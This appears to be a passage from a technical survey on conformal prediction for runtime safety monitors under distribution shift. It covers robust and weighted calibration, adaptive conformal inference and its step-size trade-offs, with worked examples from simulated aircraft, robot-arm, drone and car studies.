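Zhao and colleagues illustrate the correction with a simple experiment on a simulated F-16. They generated flights from a single one by adding independent noise to its altitude at every step, with a standard deviation of 3 ft in calibration and 3.5 ft in operation. The aircraft had to stay at or above 60 ft from step 0 to step 105. At step 100, an LSTM trained on 500 flights with the calibration noise predicted the last five steps. The target coverage was 80% (δ = 0.2), and they estimated the shift in the scores at ε = 0.142.

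With 2,000 calibration flights, the uncorrected threshold is the 1,601st smallest score, at about the 80th percentile. The corrected threshold is the 1,885th smallest ($p = \lceil 2001 \times 0.942 \rceil$), at about the 94th percentile. The corrected threshold is finite only with at least 17 flights (0.942/0.058 = 16.2, rounded up), compared with 4 if there were no shift.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the test 50 times, each time with 2,000 new calibration flights and 100 new test flights. Only the corrected monitor reached the 80% coverage target. They plot coverage as histograms and don't report averages, but the total variation bound limits the uncorrected monitor's coverage loss to about 14 percentage points.

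The correction can be much larger than the actual shift requires. If the forecast errors were normal and their standard deviation grew by a sixth, as the noise did, the uncorrected threshold would cover about 76% of flights and the corrected one about 91%. The correction has to allow for the worst case, in which all the shifted probability lands just above the threshold, because ε doesn't specify where on the scale the scores have changed.

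### Showing which part of the rule is at risk

The monitor in this experiment uses the direct method. Lindemann and colleagues' indirect method can also identify the step that causes trouble, but it divides δ among the $H$ forecast steps, so under a shift it works only if ε is smaller than δ/$H$. For the five F-16 steps, that limit would be 0.04, well below the estimated ε of 0.142.

Zhao and colleagues avoid the division by reducing each run to a single score. Their first variant computes the ratio of the forecast error at each step to $\alpha_\tau$, the largest error at that step in a separate set of runs, and keeps the largest ratio. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true state is within $\tilde C\alpha_\tau$ of its forecast at all steps simultaneously, where $\tilde C$ is the corrected threshold for the ratios. The monitor then computes the worst value of each part of the rule within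 these radii.

Suppose the corridor car's divisors are 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.20 m and $\tilde C$ is 0.9. The radii are then 0.036, 0.072, 0.108, 0.144 and 0.18 m. Subtracting these from the forecast distances of 0.62, 0.55, 0.49, 0.44 and 0.47 m gives worst cases of 0.584, 0.478, 0.382, 0.296 and 0.29 m. The last two are below the 0.3 m limit, so an engineer can see that the risk begins at the fourth step.

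The second variant calibrates the error in each elementary statement of the rule instead of the error in the state. For the statement "the distance to the wall is at least 0.3 m", a forecast that is 18 cm wrong along the corridor has no error, because it gives the same distance to the side wall. Only overestimates of the distance count as errors. The first variant counts errors in every direction, so it is usually more cautious. It must also search for the worst state within each radius, whereas the second variant only subtracts a number.

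On the F-16 example, both variants were cautious enough to reach 80% coverage under the shift even without the correction. A designer cannot rely on this margin, because its size depends on the rule and is unknown before the test. The monitor in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) also takes the worst robustness value over the enlarged prediction sets, and a negative value triggers a safety override.

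### A robot arm near a human inspector

Their main case study is a simulated Franka arm that picks up a 3 cm cube and places it at a target. The arm must bring the cube within 0.9 m of a human inspector on the way, then within 0.2 m of the target. While the cube is within 0.9 m of the inspector, its speed must not exceed 0.6 m/s. In calibration, the cube started at a random point in a square with both coordinates between 0.4 and 0.6 m. In operation, the square was shifted by 1 cm along each axis, so both coordinates were between 0.41 and 0.61 m.

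To estimate ε, Zhao and colleagues computed the scores of 800 runs from each setting. They fitted a smooth density curve to each set of scores and took half the area between the two curves. They did this for the direct method and both variants and used the largest of the three distances. The estimate was 0.051 in the test of the direct method. For the variants, they reduced each run from 917 time steps to 25 to save computation, and the estimate was 0.076.

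The starting positions allow a check on these figures. The two squares overlap in 0.95², or about 90%, of their area, so their total variation distance is 0.0975. If the simulator and controller are otherwise the same, the distance between the scores cannot exceed that (the data processing inequality), and both estimates are within this limit. Total variation suits such a shift because nearly 10% of the operating runs began where no calibration run could, so the chi-square and Kullback–Leibler divergences between whole runs would be infinite.

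Zhao and colleagues trained the forecaster on 192 runs and, for the direct method, used it to predict 516 steps from step 400. With 1,500 calibration runs and an 80% target, the correction moved the threshold from the 1,201st to the 1,278th score. They plot the direct method's coverage over 50 repetitions of 200 test runs each but do not state averages. A shift of 0.051 could have lowered the uncorrected monitor's coverage by at most about five percentage points, so this is a mild test.

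Both variants covered more than 80% of runs and gave lower robustness estimates than the direct method. Their estimates were still higher than those of the 2022 indirect method, so they would cause fewer needless alarms. However, the study left out unsuccessful grasps and kept only runs that ended with the cube near its target, whereas a monitor in a factory would also have to handle dropped cubes.

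### Rules about space and time for groups of machines

A drone in a swarm may have to stay in contact with the others. STL cannot express this conveniently because the relevant neighbours change as the drones move. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the monitors to spatio-temporal reach and escape logic (STREL), which adds operators for paths through a network. The "reach" operator, for instance, requires a route of limited length from one machine to another, on which every machine before the endpoint satisfies a condition. STREL formulas also have robustness values, so the calibration works as before.

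In the experiment, simulated drones fly between 14 obstacles. Drone 1 must avoid the ground and the obstacles and reach the far side in time. It must also always have a short communication route to some drone below 50 m, which can communicate with an observer on the ground. The swarm's reference speed was 6 in calibration and 5.9 in operation. For an ordinary STL rule about a single drone, this change of less than 2% produced an estimated ε of 0.172, which is 86% of the permitted error δ of 0.2.

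The table gives the position of the threshold among the sorted scores, which follows from δ, ε and $K$.

| Study | δ | ε | Runs | Position, uncorrected | Position, corrected | Fewest runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 0.2 | 0.142 | 2,000 | 1,601 | 1,885 | 17 |
| Robot arm, direct | 0.2 | 0.051 | 1,500 | 1,201 | 1,278 | 6 |
| Robot arm, variants | 0.2 | 0.076 | 1,500 | 1,201 | 1,315 | 8 |
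| One drone, STL rule | 0.2 | 0.172 | 500 | 401 | 487 | 35 |
| Five drones, STREL rule | 0.2 | 0.140 | 500 | 401 | 471 | 16 |
| Five drones, three predictors | 0.3 | 0.217 | 500 | 351 | 460 | 12 |

For the STREL rule with five drones, the uncorrected direct method fell short of 80% coverage. A further test compared three trajectory predictors with a 70% target and the same ε for all. The corrected direct method covered 78% of 100 test runs with an LSTM, 69% with a convolutional network and 87% with a transformer, which was the least accurate forecaster. The 69% is within chance variation of the target. Both interpretable variants covered every test run with every predictor. Since the target allows failures in up to 30% of runs, their bounds are far too cautious and will cause many needless alarms.

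The methods also differ in computing time. With ten drones, the direct method took 47 seconds to calibrate and about 0.09 seconds per test run. The first variant calibrated in 0.2 seconds but then needed 7.8 seconds per run to search for worst cases, which is too slow for a swarm in flight. The second variant took 23 seconds to calibrate and 0.19 seconds per run. These times exclude the forecasts.

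### Reweighting when the change is known

Robust conformal prediction allows for every shift of a given size, including many that could not occur. Under covariate shift, engineers who know how the mix of situations has changed can correct for that change alone. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight the calibration scores by the likelihood ratio $w(x)$, the probability density of situation $x$ in operation divided by its density in calibration. Each calibration score gets the share

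$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} w(x_j) + w(x)},$$

where $x$ is the new situation. The new case gets the share $w(x)/(\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x))$, which counts as an infinitely large score because its outcome is still unknown. The threshold is the smallest value at which the shares of the scores up to it add up to 1 − δ.

The proof adapts the rank argument. Suppose we know all $K+1$ cases but not which one came from operation. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the operational one. After a covariate shift, each case's probability is proportional to its likelihood ratio, so the cases' shares of the total ratio give the probability that the new score takes each value.

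Suppose the corridor car has 100 calibration runs, 90 on straight stretches and 10 at corners, and moves to a new track where half the runs are at corners. Each straight run gets weight 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each corner run gets weight 0.5/0.1 = 5, for a total of 100. If the car is now at a corner, the current run adds a weight of 5, which is 5/105, or 4.8%, of the new total. The monitor treats this run's unknown score as infinite. With δ = 0.1 the threshold is still finite, but with δ = 0.04 the current run's share exceeds the permitted error, so the threshold is infinite and the alarm is always on.

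Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size, commonly estimated as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here that gives 36 instead of 100. Tibshirani and colleagues observed this effect on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test data so that the likelihood ratio was known exactly, and averaged over 5,000 random splits with a 90% target. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% without a shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from split to split.

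For a monitor, the situation is everything observed so far and the outcome is the rest of the run. If the car meets more corners, only the situations change, but if its tyres wear, the same observations lead to a different future and correct weights would not restore the guarantee. Cauchois and colleagues note Michael Jordan's argument that pure covariate shift is no more plausible in practice than other shifts, especially when unobserved factors affect the outcome.

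Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, combine weighting with STL for a different task, learning a rule that sorts complete trajectories into two classes, such as normal and anomalous ship behaviour. They argue that covariate shift is a natural assumption here because whether a complete trajectory satisfies a rule depends only on the trajectory, not on conditions such as the weather. This argument does not apply to a forecasting monitor, which sees only the beginning of a trajectory.

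Wang and colleagues estimate the likelihood ratio from distances. If the $k$-th nearest training trajectory is farther away than the $k$-th nearest deployment trajectory, the current trajectory is more typical of deployment. The estimate is the training distance divided by the deployment distance, raised to the power of the number of dimensions. A distance ratio of 1.2 gives a weight of about 6 in 10 dimensions and 80 million in 100, so they clip the weights to a fixed range. They also leave out the new case's own share of the total weight, which the exact guarantee requires. In their tests, weighted and standard conformal prediction gave nearly identical results. They attribute this to an earlier step that had already adapted the learned rule to deployment data, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether weighting helps.

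Barber and colleagues note that weighted conformal prediction needs a high-dimensional likelihood ratio that is exact or well approximated. A test outside robotics shows how an approximation can fail without any visible error. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) studied four classifiers that screen prompts to language models for harmful content. Leong trained a simple model to distinguish old from new prompts using the classifiers' internal values (768 to 4,096 per prompt), and used its output as the likelihood ratio. For three of the four classifiers, the model separated the two groups perfectly. Every calibration weight then fell to the lower limit of 0.1, and because the weights were equal, the correction had almost no effect. Equal weights also put the effective sample size at its maximum of 300, which an engineer might easily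 mistake for a good sign.

Compressing the values to 32 dimensions raised coverage on real attempts to bypass the safeguards from 55.5% to 88.5% for the classifier Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, against a 90% target. At 128 dimensions the estimates collapsed again. Leong measured this improvement for only one kind of shift, and it was not a pure covariate shift, because his calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones were all harmful. Nobody has shown the same collapse in an STL monitor, but the conditions for it exist, since the robot-arm monitor has observed about 1,600 numbers per run by step 400.

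### Where ε comes from

Robust conformal prediction guarantees coverage only if the shift is no larger than ε, and engineers have to choose ε before they have much experience of the new conditions. Zhao and colleagues used 800 runs from the operating distribution to estimate ε for the robot arm. An engineer could instead use those runs to recalibrate the monitor and get the ordinary conformal guarantee, which doesn't need ε. For a target of 80% coverage, four runs from the operating distribution are enough to give a finite threshold.

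The estimate is also imprecise when the shift is small. If scores are roughly normal, two samples of 800 from the *same* distribution would typically come out about 0.04 apart, because random bumps in the two density curves add to the area between them. The estimate of 0.051 for the direct method is therefore hard to tell from no shift. Overestimating the shift in this way is safe, but smoothing the curves can also hide a sharp difference between the distributions, and underestimating the shift is unsafe.

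An ε that bounds the shift in scores is valid only for one rule and one predictor. A single value for all rules requires bounding the shift between whole trajectories, as the formal assumption of Zhao and colleagues does, and that shift can be far larger than the shift in scores. In the F-16 example, the two distributions have different noise at each of 106 steps. The distance between them is about 0.07 for a single altitude reading but about 0.74 for the whole flight, because the small differences add up to strong evidence of which noise level produced the flight. With an ε that large and δ = 0.2, no finite threshold would be possible.

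Sometimes a physical tolerance sets the bound on the shift, as with the robot arm's starting square. Otherwise engineers have to extrapolate from shifts they have seen. Cauchois and colleagues propose a way to estimate plausible shifts, which they call "well-motivated, but still heuristic". It is risky to assume that there is no shift because the procedure is unchanged. Cauchois and colleagues cite researchers who rebuilt two standard image test sets by closely following the original instructions and still saw accuracy fall by 3 to 15% on one and by more than 11% on the other.

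Zhao and colleagues reply that they estimate ε only to validate their algorithms. In practice, they say, it is a tuning parameter, like the uncertainty bounds in robust control, which designs controllers for a stated range of model errors. This reply has some merit. The assumption is explicit, so a reviewer can dispute the value of ε, whereas an ordinary conformal monitor assumes a shift of exactly zero. The guarantee also applies to each new run and requires no outcomes from operation. Runs may come from different distributions, as long as each distribution lies within ε of the calibration distribution.

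If the permitted shift ε is smaller than the true shift ε*, the guarantee weakens gradually. For total variation, coverage is still at least 1 − δ − (ε* − ε), and Cauchois and colleagues prove the corresponding bound for other divergences. If the F-16's scores had shifted by 0.3 in total variation instead of 0.142, the guaranteed share of bounds that hold would have fallen from 80% to 64%. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.04, a true shift of 0.3 lowers the guarantee to 69%, so the miss rate could be six times the permitted 5%. Shifts of that size do occur, and in the racing-car tests of Lin and colleagues the shift exceeded the permitted ε. The threshold is fixed, so it does not adjust however many misses follow.

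## Recalibrating at every step: adaptive conformal inference

While a machine operates, its monitor can check each forecast against what happened and count the misses. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), introduced by Gibbs and Candès (2021) in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjusts the error level after every hit or miss, which brings the long-run share of misses to the target on any sequence of data. Lin and colleagues set the corridor car's threshold this way. The derivation below assumes that each outcome arrives before the next forecast, but a forecast of the next five steps takes five steps to check.

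### The update

Let δ be the target error rate and $\delta_t$ the error level that the monitor uses at step $t$. The threshold $C_t$ is the conformal quantile of the past scores at level $1-\delta_t$. Let $e_t$ be 1 if the new score exceeds $C_t$ (a miss) and 0 if it does not (a hit). The monitor then sets

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t),$$

where γ is the step size. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005. One miss cancels nine hits, so the level drifts neither up nor down if one forecast in ten misses.

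Suppose that the monitor starts at the target level with a fixed list of 999 past scores, and that every forecast then misses.

| Misses in a row | Level $\delta_t$ | Threshold among the 999 sorted scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1000 | 900th |
| 1 | 0.0955 | 905th |
| 10 | 0.0550 | 945th |
| 20 | 0.0100 | 990th |
| 22 | 0.0010 | 999th, the largest |
| 23 | −0.0035 | infinite |

When the level is negative, the threshold would have to cover more than 100% of cases. No past score is large enough, so the threshold must be infinite and the monitor raises an alarm whatever the forecast. The lower bound on the robustness value is then minus infinity, which always holds, so the step counts as a hit and the level rises by 0.0005.

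After nine such steps the level is back at 0.001 and the threshold equals the largest old score. If the floor is now so slippery that every new error exceeds all the old ones, the next forecast misses and the level returns to −0.0035. The monitor would repeat this cycle of nine alarms and one miss for as long as the car drove, with a miss rate of exactly 10%. In practice, engineers also update the list of scores. Lin and colleagues' monitor adds each new score to it, and Gibbs and Candès used only the latest 1,250 scores when they tested on share prices. The list then includes large new errors, so the threshold can settle at a finite value that fits them.

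### Proof of the long-run guarantee

The level $\delta_t$ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, because each update changes it by less than γ and a level outside the range from 0 to 1 always moves back toward that range. If the level is below 0, the threshold is infinite, so the step is a hit and the level rises. If it is above 1, the method sets the threshold to minus infinity, so the step is a miss and the level falls.

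Adding up the updates from step 1 to step $T$ cancels all the intermediate levels:

$$\delta_{T+1} = \delta_1 + \gamma\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\delta - e_t).$$

Rearranging gives the gap between the actual share of misses and the target,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \delta = \frac{\delta_1 - \delta_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

Since $\delta_{T+1}$ is at least −γ and at most 1 + γ,

$$-\frac{1-\delta_1+\gamma}{\gamma T} \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \delta \;\le\; \frac{\delta_1+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

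Both limits shrink to zero as $T$ grows. The proof does not assume exchangeability, independence or any probability distribution. The bound holds even if an opponent sees the threshold before choosing each outcome. It also holds for an arbitrarily bad forecaster, though the monitor will then raise many alarms.

The proof depends on allowing an infinite threshold. Suppose an engineer caps the threshold at the largest calibration score to avoid constant alarms. If every new error exceeds that score, every step is a miss and the level falls by 0.0045 each time. The equation for the gap still holds, but $\delta_{T+1}$ no longer has a lower limit, so the equation doesn't bound the gap, and the share of misses stays at 100%. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) notes that some practitioners may clip ACI in this way and that the clipped method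 has no guarantee.

At a level above 1, the monitor would never raise an alarm, however dangerous the forecast. Capping the level at, say, 0.2 prevents this. The cap can only lower the level, so the equation for the gap becomes an inequality that still limits misses from above. The only guarantee lost is the one against excessive caution.

### The bound in numbers

With $\delta_1 = \delta = 0.1$ and γ = 0.005, the upper limit is 0.105/(0.005 $T$), or 21/$T$. Lin and colleagues state their monitor's guarantee in this one-sided form. However long it runs, the monitor can make at most 21 misses more than the target allows. After 200 steps, the guaranteed coverage is therefore 79.5% instead of 90%. The possible shortfall drops to 1 percentage point only after 2,100 steps.

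The simulated corridor runs last at most 200 steps, so the guarantee for a single run is weak. If the monitor carries its level and scores over from one run to the next, the 21 extra misses are spread over the whole deployment, and the shortfall falls below 1 point after 11 full-length runs. A monitor that resets its level to 0.1 at the start of each run could make 21 extra misses in every run.

The limit on excess caution is much looser, at 181/$T$. It takes 1,800 hits in a row to raise the level from 0.1 to 1. At ten readings per second, a monitor with far too high a threshold could go three minutes without a miss before the update fully corrected it.

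Gibbs and Candès argue that this bound can't be improved much without assumptions about the starting level. In a simplified model where one ideal level $\delta^*$ would give exactly 90% coverage, they calculate that the average gap after many steps is $|\delta_1 - \delta^*|/(\gamma T)$. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from the distance between the starting level and the ideal one, so engineers who can roughly predict the operating conditions may reduce it by choosing a better starting level.

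### The step size

A larger γ tightens the long-run bound but makes the level jump more at each step. The following figures are for δ = 0.1.

| γ | Extra misses that the bound permits | Steps until the possible shortfall is 1 point | Misses in a row until the threshold is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 101 | 10,100 | 112 |
| 0.005 | 21 | 2,100 | 23 |
| 0.02 | 6 | 600 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 200 | 2 |

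At γ = 0.1, a single miss lowers the level from 0.1 to 0.01, which moves the threshold from the 900th to the 990th of 999 scores. The monitor then becomes very cautious after every miss, even though a well-calibrated monitor should miss on one step in ten. At γ = 0.001, the level barely moves and the method behaves almost like ordinary conformal prediction.

For a more precise answer, Gibbs and Candès assume that the environment moves randomly between hidden states and that the scoring function and the list of scores stay fixed. Let $M_t$ be the true probability of a miss at step $t$ and $D$ the average change in the ideal level from one step to the next. Once the method has settled down,

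$$\mathbb{E}\big[(M_t-\delta)^2\big] \le \frac{L(1+\gamma)}{\gamma}\,D + \frac{L}{2}\,\gamma,$$

where $L$ measures how steeply the miss probability depends on the level. The first term is the cost of lagging behind the changes, and the second is the cost of the level's own jitter. The sum is smallest at γ = √(2$D$). A step size of 0.005 is therefore best if the ideal level moves by 0.0000125 per step, or 0.0125 over 1,000 steps in one direction. Even then, with $L$ = 1, the bound allows a typical gap of about 7 percentage points between the miss probability and the target. If the ideal level moves by 0.001 per step, the best γ is about 0.045. Engineers rarely know $D$ in advance, so they cannot apply the formula directly.

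Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 because it kept the level fairly stable in their tests while still following visible shifts. They predicted the daily volatility of 12 shares and measured coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days. ACI's coverage stayed within the range expected if each prediction missed independently with 10% probability. A fixed level of 0.1 clearly failed for some shares, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. In a second test, they predicted vote totals in some 3,000 US counties, which reported from east to west. ACI held about 90% coverage, while the fixed level lost coverage whenever reporting moved to a new time zone.

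Lin and colleagues adopted δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005 from that paper for simulated drives of at most 200 steps. Nothing suggests that a γ suited to years of share prices also suits drives that short, and the results in the table support a larger value.

The score matters as well as the step size. In the share-price test, Gibbs and Candès divided each error by the predicted volatility. Without this division, coverage varied much more, because the typical size of the errors kept changing and the level had to be adjusted in response. A monitor for a car could similarly divide the forecast error by its usual size in the current situation, so that the level need not change at every corner.

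### Updating the threshold itself

ACI picks its threshold from the list of past scores, so with a fixed list it has nothing to offer between the largest old score and infinity. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani avoid this gap by applying the update to the threshold:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t + \eta(e_t - \delta).$$

The step size η now has the same unit as the score. With η = 0.05 m, a miss raises the corridor car's threshold by 0.045 m and a hit lowers it by 0.005 m. If forecast errors suddenly grew to 0.40 m while the threshold was 0.11 m, seven misses in a row would raise it to 0.425 m, enough to cover the new errors.

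If no score is larger than $b$ in absolute value and the threshold starts at zero, the share of misses differs from δ by at most $(b+\eta)/(\eta T)$. With $b$ = 1 m and η = 0.05 m, this is again 21/$T$. Engineers can run the method without knowing $b$. The proof still relies on a threshold at which no forecast can miss, but any threshold above $b$ is now enough, so it need not be infinite. This makes little practical difference for the corridor car, because the true margin on a straight stretch never exceeds 0.45 m, and a threshold of 0.5 m produces the same constant alarm as an infinite one.

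In a test on the daily opening price of Amazon shares, the coverage of both methods oscillated around 90% with small step sizes and stayed close to 90% with larger ones. At the larger step sizes, ACI frequently produced infinite intervals, while the direct update made much milder corrections. Angelopoulos and his co-authors set η to a tenth of the largest recent score in most tests, so that it grows with the errors.

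They also show that ACI is a special case of the direct update. ACI tracks a quantile of the new scores' ranks among the old scores, rather than a quantile of the scores themselves. Ranks always lie between 0 and 1, so ACI needs no bound on the scores.

### Borrowing from control engineering

The direct update corrects the threshold in proportion to the latest error, which control engineers call proportional control. Many industrial controllers add an integral term, which responds to the accumulated error, and a derivative term, which corrects for the expected future error. The combination is a PID controller, and Angelopoulos and his co-authors build a conformal version of it.

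The integral term depends on the running total of excess misses, $\sum_i (e_i - \delta)$. It stays small while the total is small and grows to infinity as the total approaches a limit, which forces a hit. The limit may rise with time, as long as it rises more slowly than the number of steps $T$. This gives long-run coverage even if the scores have no upper bound.

They replace the derivative term with a second model, called a scorecaster, trained to predict the next score's quantile. The long-run guarantee holds for any scorecaster, however inaccurate, as long as its predictions stay within the same bound as the scores. For the corridor car, a scorecaster could learn that forecasts are poor just before corners and raise the threshold in advance, whereas the plain update reacts only after a miss.

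The largest gain in their tests came from forecasts of Covid-19 deaths in California four weeks ahead. During the winter wave of 2020–21, the official ensemble's 80% intervals missed in 8 of 10 weeks. The PID method's intervals missed in 3, because the scorecaster had learned from errors in other states, where the wave arrived at about the same time. Coverage was still below 80%. On data without a predictable pattern, a scorecaster only adds noise, and in some of the share-price tests a generic one made coverage less stable.

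### Several step sizes at once, or none

Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, run eight copies of ACI in parallel, with step sizes that double from 0.001 to 0.128. After each outcome, the method compares each copy's level with the level that would just have covered the outcome, and scores the difference with the pinball loss, an asymmetric penalty also used to train quantile networks. It then averages the copies' levels, giving more weight to copies with low recent losses. Each copy keeps a small minimum weight, so its weight can rise quickly when conditions change, even after a long run of high losses.

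They compared this method, DtACI, with two others on simulated data. AgACI, by Zaffran and colleagues (2022), also combines several copies of ACI but weights old and new losses equally. MVP, by Bastani and colleagues, picks the level with the best past coverage from a grid. On stable data, AgACI and MVP were slightly more accurate than DtACI. Under smooth drift, DtACI and AgACI performed almost identically, and MVP hardly adapted. When the jumps in the data grew from ±0.075 to ±1.5 and later shrank again, AgACI was slow to increase its step size and never reduced it afterwards.

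DtACI has a weaker guarantee than ACI. With constant settings, its long-run share of misses can differ slightly from δ, although Gibbs and Candès found the difference too small to matter in their examples. If the settings shrink over time, the share converges to δ, but the method then gives more weight to old data and reacts more slowly.

Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, remove the step size by treating the problem as investing in two imaginary stocks. With δ = 0.1, one stock returns ten times the stake after a miss and nothing after a hit, and the other returns 1.11 times the stake after a hit and nothing after a miss. If misses occur at random at a rate of exactly 10%, no split of the money makes a profit on average. If they occur more or less often, some fixed split does, and an algorithm from portfolio theory earns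 almost as much as the best fixed split without knowing it in advance. Controlling the investor's wealth limits how far the miss rate can stray from 10%.

Liu and colleagues report better trade-offs between interval size and coverage than earlier online methods. They also derive a finite-time bound for an older method without a step size, which Podkopaev and colleagues proposed in 2024. If scores never exceed 1 and δ = 0.1, this bound keeps coverage after 10,000 steps within about 5.5 points of the target. Over the same number of steps, ACI with γ = 0.005 limits excess misses to 0.2 points. Avoiding the step size therefore doesn't help an engineer who cares mainly about the worst case, but the older method's bound holds even if the scores keep growing over time.

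### Shrinking steps and resets

A constant step size makes the threshold move after every outcome, even if the data are stable and the threshold is already right. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* that, under the direct update, the true coverage falls to 0 at infinitely many steps and rises to 1 at infinitely many others, even with independent data from one distribution and a fixed scoring function. Each hit lowers the threshold, and in unlimited time some streak of hits will be long enough to take it below every possible score. Such extremes may never occur in a single drive.

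Their remedy is to shrink the steps over time, for example in proportion to $t^{-0.6}$. On stable data the threshold then converges to the correct quantile, so coverage converges to the target at each step as well as on average. On arbitrary data, the long-run guarantee still holds but is weaker. For scores between 0 and 1 and a first step size of 1, average coverage over 10,000 steps can miss the target by up to $2/10{,}000^{0.4}$, or about 5 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for a constant step size of 0.05.

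Small steps make the threshold slow to adapt when conditions change. By step 10,000 the step size in this example is 0.004, so if a sudden shift required a threshold 0.2 higher, there would be more than 50 misses before the threshold reached that level. Angelopoulos and his co-authors also prove a bound for step sizes that may grow again. An engineer can reset the step size whenever a shift seems likely, and the long-run error still goes to zero if resets are rare and the step size does not shrink too fast between resets.

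DriftOCP, by Liang and colleagues, uses a statistical test to decide when to reset. It divides time into rounds of 3, 9, 27, 81 steps and so on, and keeps the threshold fixed within each round at the quantile of the previous round's scores. After every outcome, it checks each stretch of the current round that ends at the present step, dividing the difference between the actual and expected number of hits by the square root of the stretch's length. If any result exceeds a limit, DriftOCP treats this as a change in distribution and returns to a round of three steps, so the old scores soon drop out of the calibration.

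Checking coverage over every interval matters when the drift changes direction. If coverage is too high for a while and then too low, the two deviations cancel in a count from the start of the round, but a count from the turning point shows the shortfall.

For smooth drift, Liang and colleagues show that the total gap between coverage and target over $T$ steps is at most of order $\sqrt{T} + V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, where $V$ is the sum of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances between successive score distributions. With $V = 1$ and 10,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the average gap is about 5.6 percentage points. In the worst case, no threshold based on past scores can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

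The limit in their proof is very high, at 24√(log 4τ) for a round that begins at step τ. Even if every forecast missed, the test could not trigger a reset in the first 9,000 steps, so until then the method would adapt only through its scheduled new rounds. An engineer would need a much lower limit, which would raise the risk of needless resets. The proof also assumes independent scores, but a car's successive forecasts overlap, so its misses come in clusters that could easily trigger a reset without any drift.

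### Accuracy at each step against accuracy in the long run

A monitor can achieve exactly 90% long-run coverage without looking at any data, by setting its threshold to infinity at nine steps out of ten and to minus infinity at the tenth. Its coverage is then 100% at most steps and 0% at the others, an average gap of 18 points per step from the 90% target. Liang and colleagues use a similar example to argue for judging methods by the gap at each step. ACI's cycle of nine alarms and one miss is almost as uninformative as this monitor.

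Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show that guaranteeing long-run coverage can conflict with accurate coverage at each step, even on stable data. They consider methods whose share of misses must stay within κ$T^{-\beta}$ of δ after any number of steps $T$, on every possible sequence. A larger β means a stricter guarantee, and ACI with a constant step size has β = 1. They then add up the gaps between true coverage and target over $T$ steps when the data are independent draws from one distribution. The smallest achievable total grows in proportion to √$T$ if β is at most 1/2 and to $T^\beta$ if β is larger. Guaranteeing a long-run error that shrinks faster than $T^{-1/2}$ therefore makes coverage less accurate on average across steps.

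The √$T$ arises because the monitor has to learn its threshold from past scores. With $t$ past scores, its coverage error is at most about 1/(2√$t$) on average, and no method avoids an error of that order.

The rest of the problem comes from chance. Suppose a monitor has the perfect threshold, so that each forecast misses with probability exactly 10%, independently of the others. The number of misses in $T$ steps then has mean 0.1$T$ and standard deviation √(0.09$T$), which is 30 misses after 10,000 steps and 300 after a million. If the guarantee allows a deviation of only 21 misses at any time, the perfect threshold will eventually violate it. The method must therefore depart from that threshold repeatedly, forcing a hit when misses have been too frequent and a miss when they have been too rare. At each of these steps, coverage is 100% or 0% instead of 90%.

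If β is below 1/2, the permitted deviation grows faster than chance variation. With κ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the permitted deviation after 10,000 steps is 315 misses, about ten times the typical chance variation of 30, so the method almost never intervenes. With β = 0.7, the permitted deviation is only 8 misses, and the method intervenes frequently.

The best method in theory, used by Gui and colleagues, takes the ordinary conformal threshold from all past scores and overrides it only when the next outcome could break the long-run limit. ACI intervenes at every step, which makes it less accurate than necessary on stable data, even when its step size shrinks over time. The table shows the factor by which each error shrinks when a run becomes 100 times longer.

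| β | Permitted long-run error | Average gap per step, best method | Average gap per step, ACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 100 | does not shrink | does not shrink |

Simulations with 250,000 steps and 500 repetitions agreed with these rates. The overriding method accumulated smaller gaps than ACI for β = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, even though ACI started from the correct threshold.

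The conflict is milder for a safety monitor than the main result suggests, because it arises from limiting deviations in both directions. Gui and colleagues also treat guarantees with separate limits for too many and too few misses, where the looser limit determines the rate. A monitor that strictly limits only excess misses therefore keeps the √$T$ rate. It never has to stay silent on purpose to force a miss, but it must occasionally force an alarm to maintain the guarantee. A short run may need no forced alarms, because chance variation in the number of misses reaches a typical size of 21 only after about 4,900 steps, or eight minutes at ten readings per second.

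These results concern independent data, but a car's misses come in clusters. Clustering makes the number of misses vary more, so a fixed allowance runs out sooner and forced alarms begin earlier. The ordinary threshold that the overriding method falls back on also weighs all past scores equally, so it adapts slowly to a shift. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep coverage accurate at each step under drift without giving up the long-run guarantee.

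## Retraining the predictor alongside the recalibration

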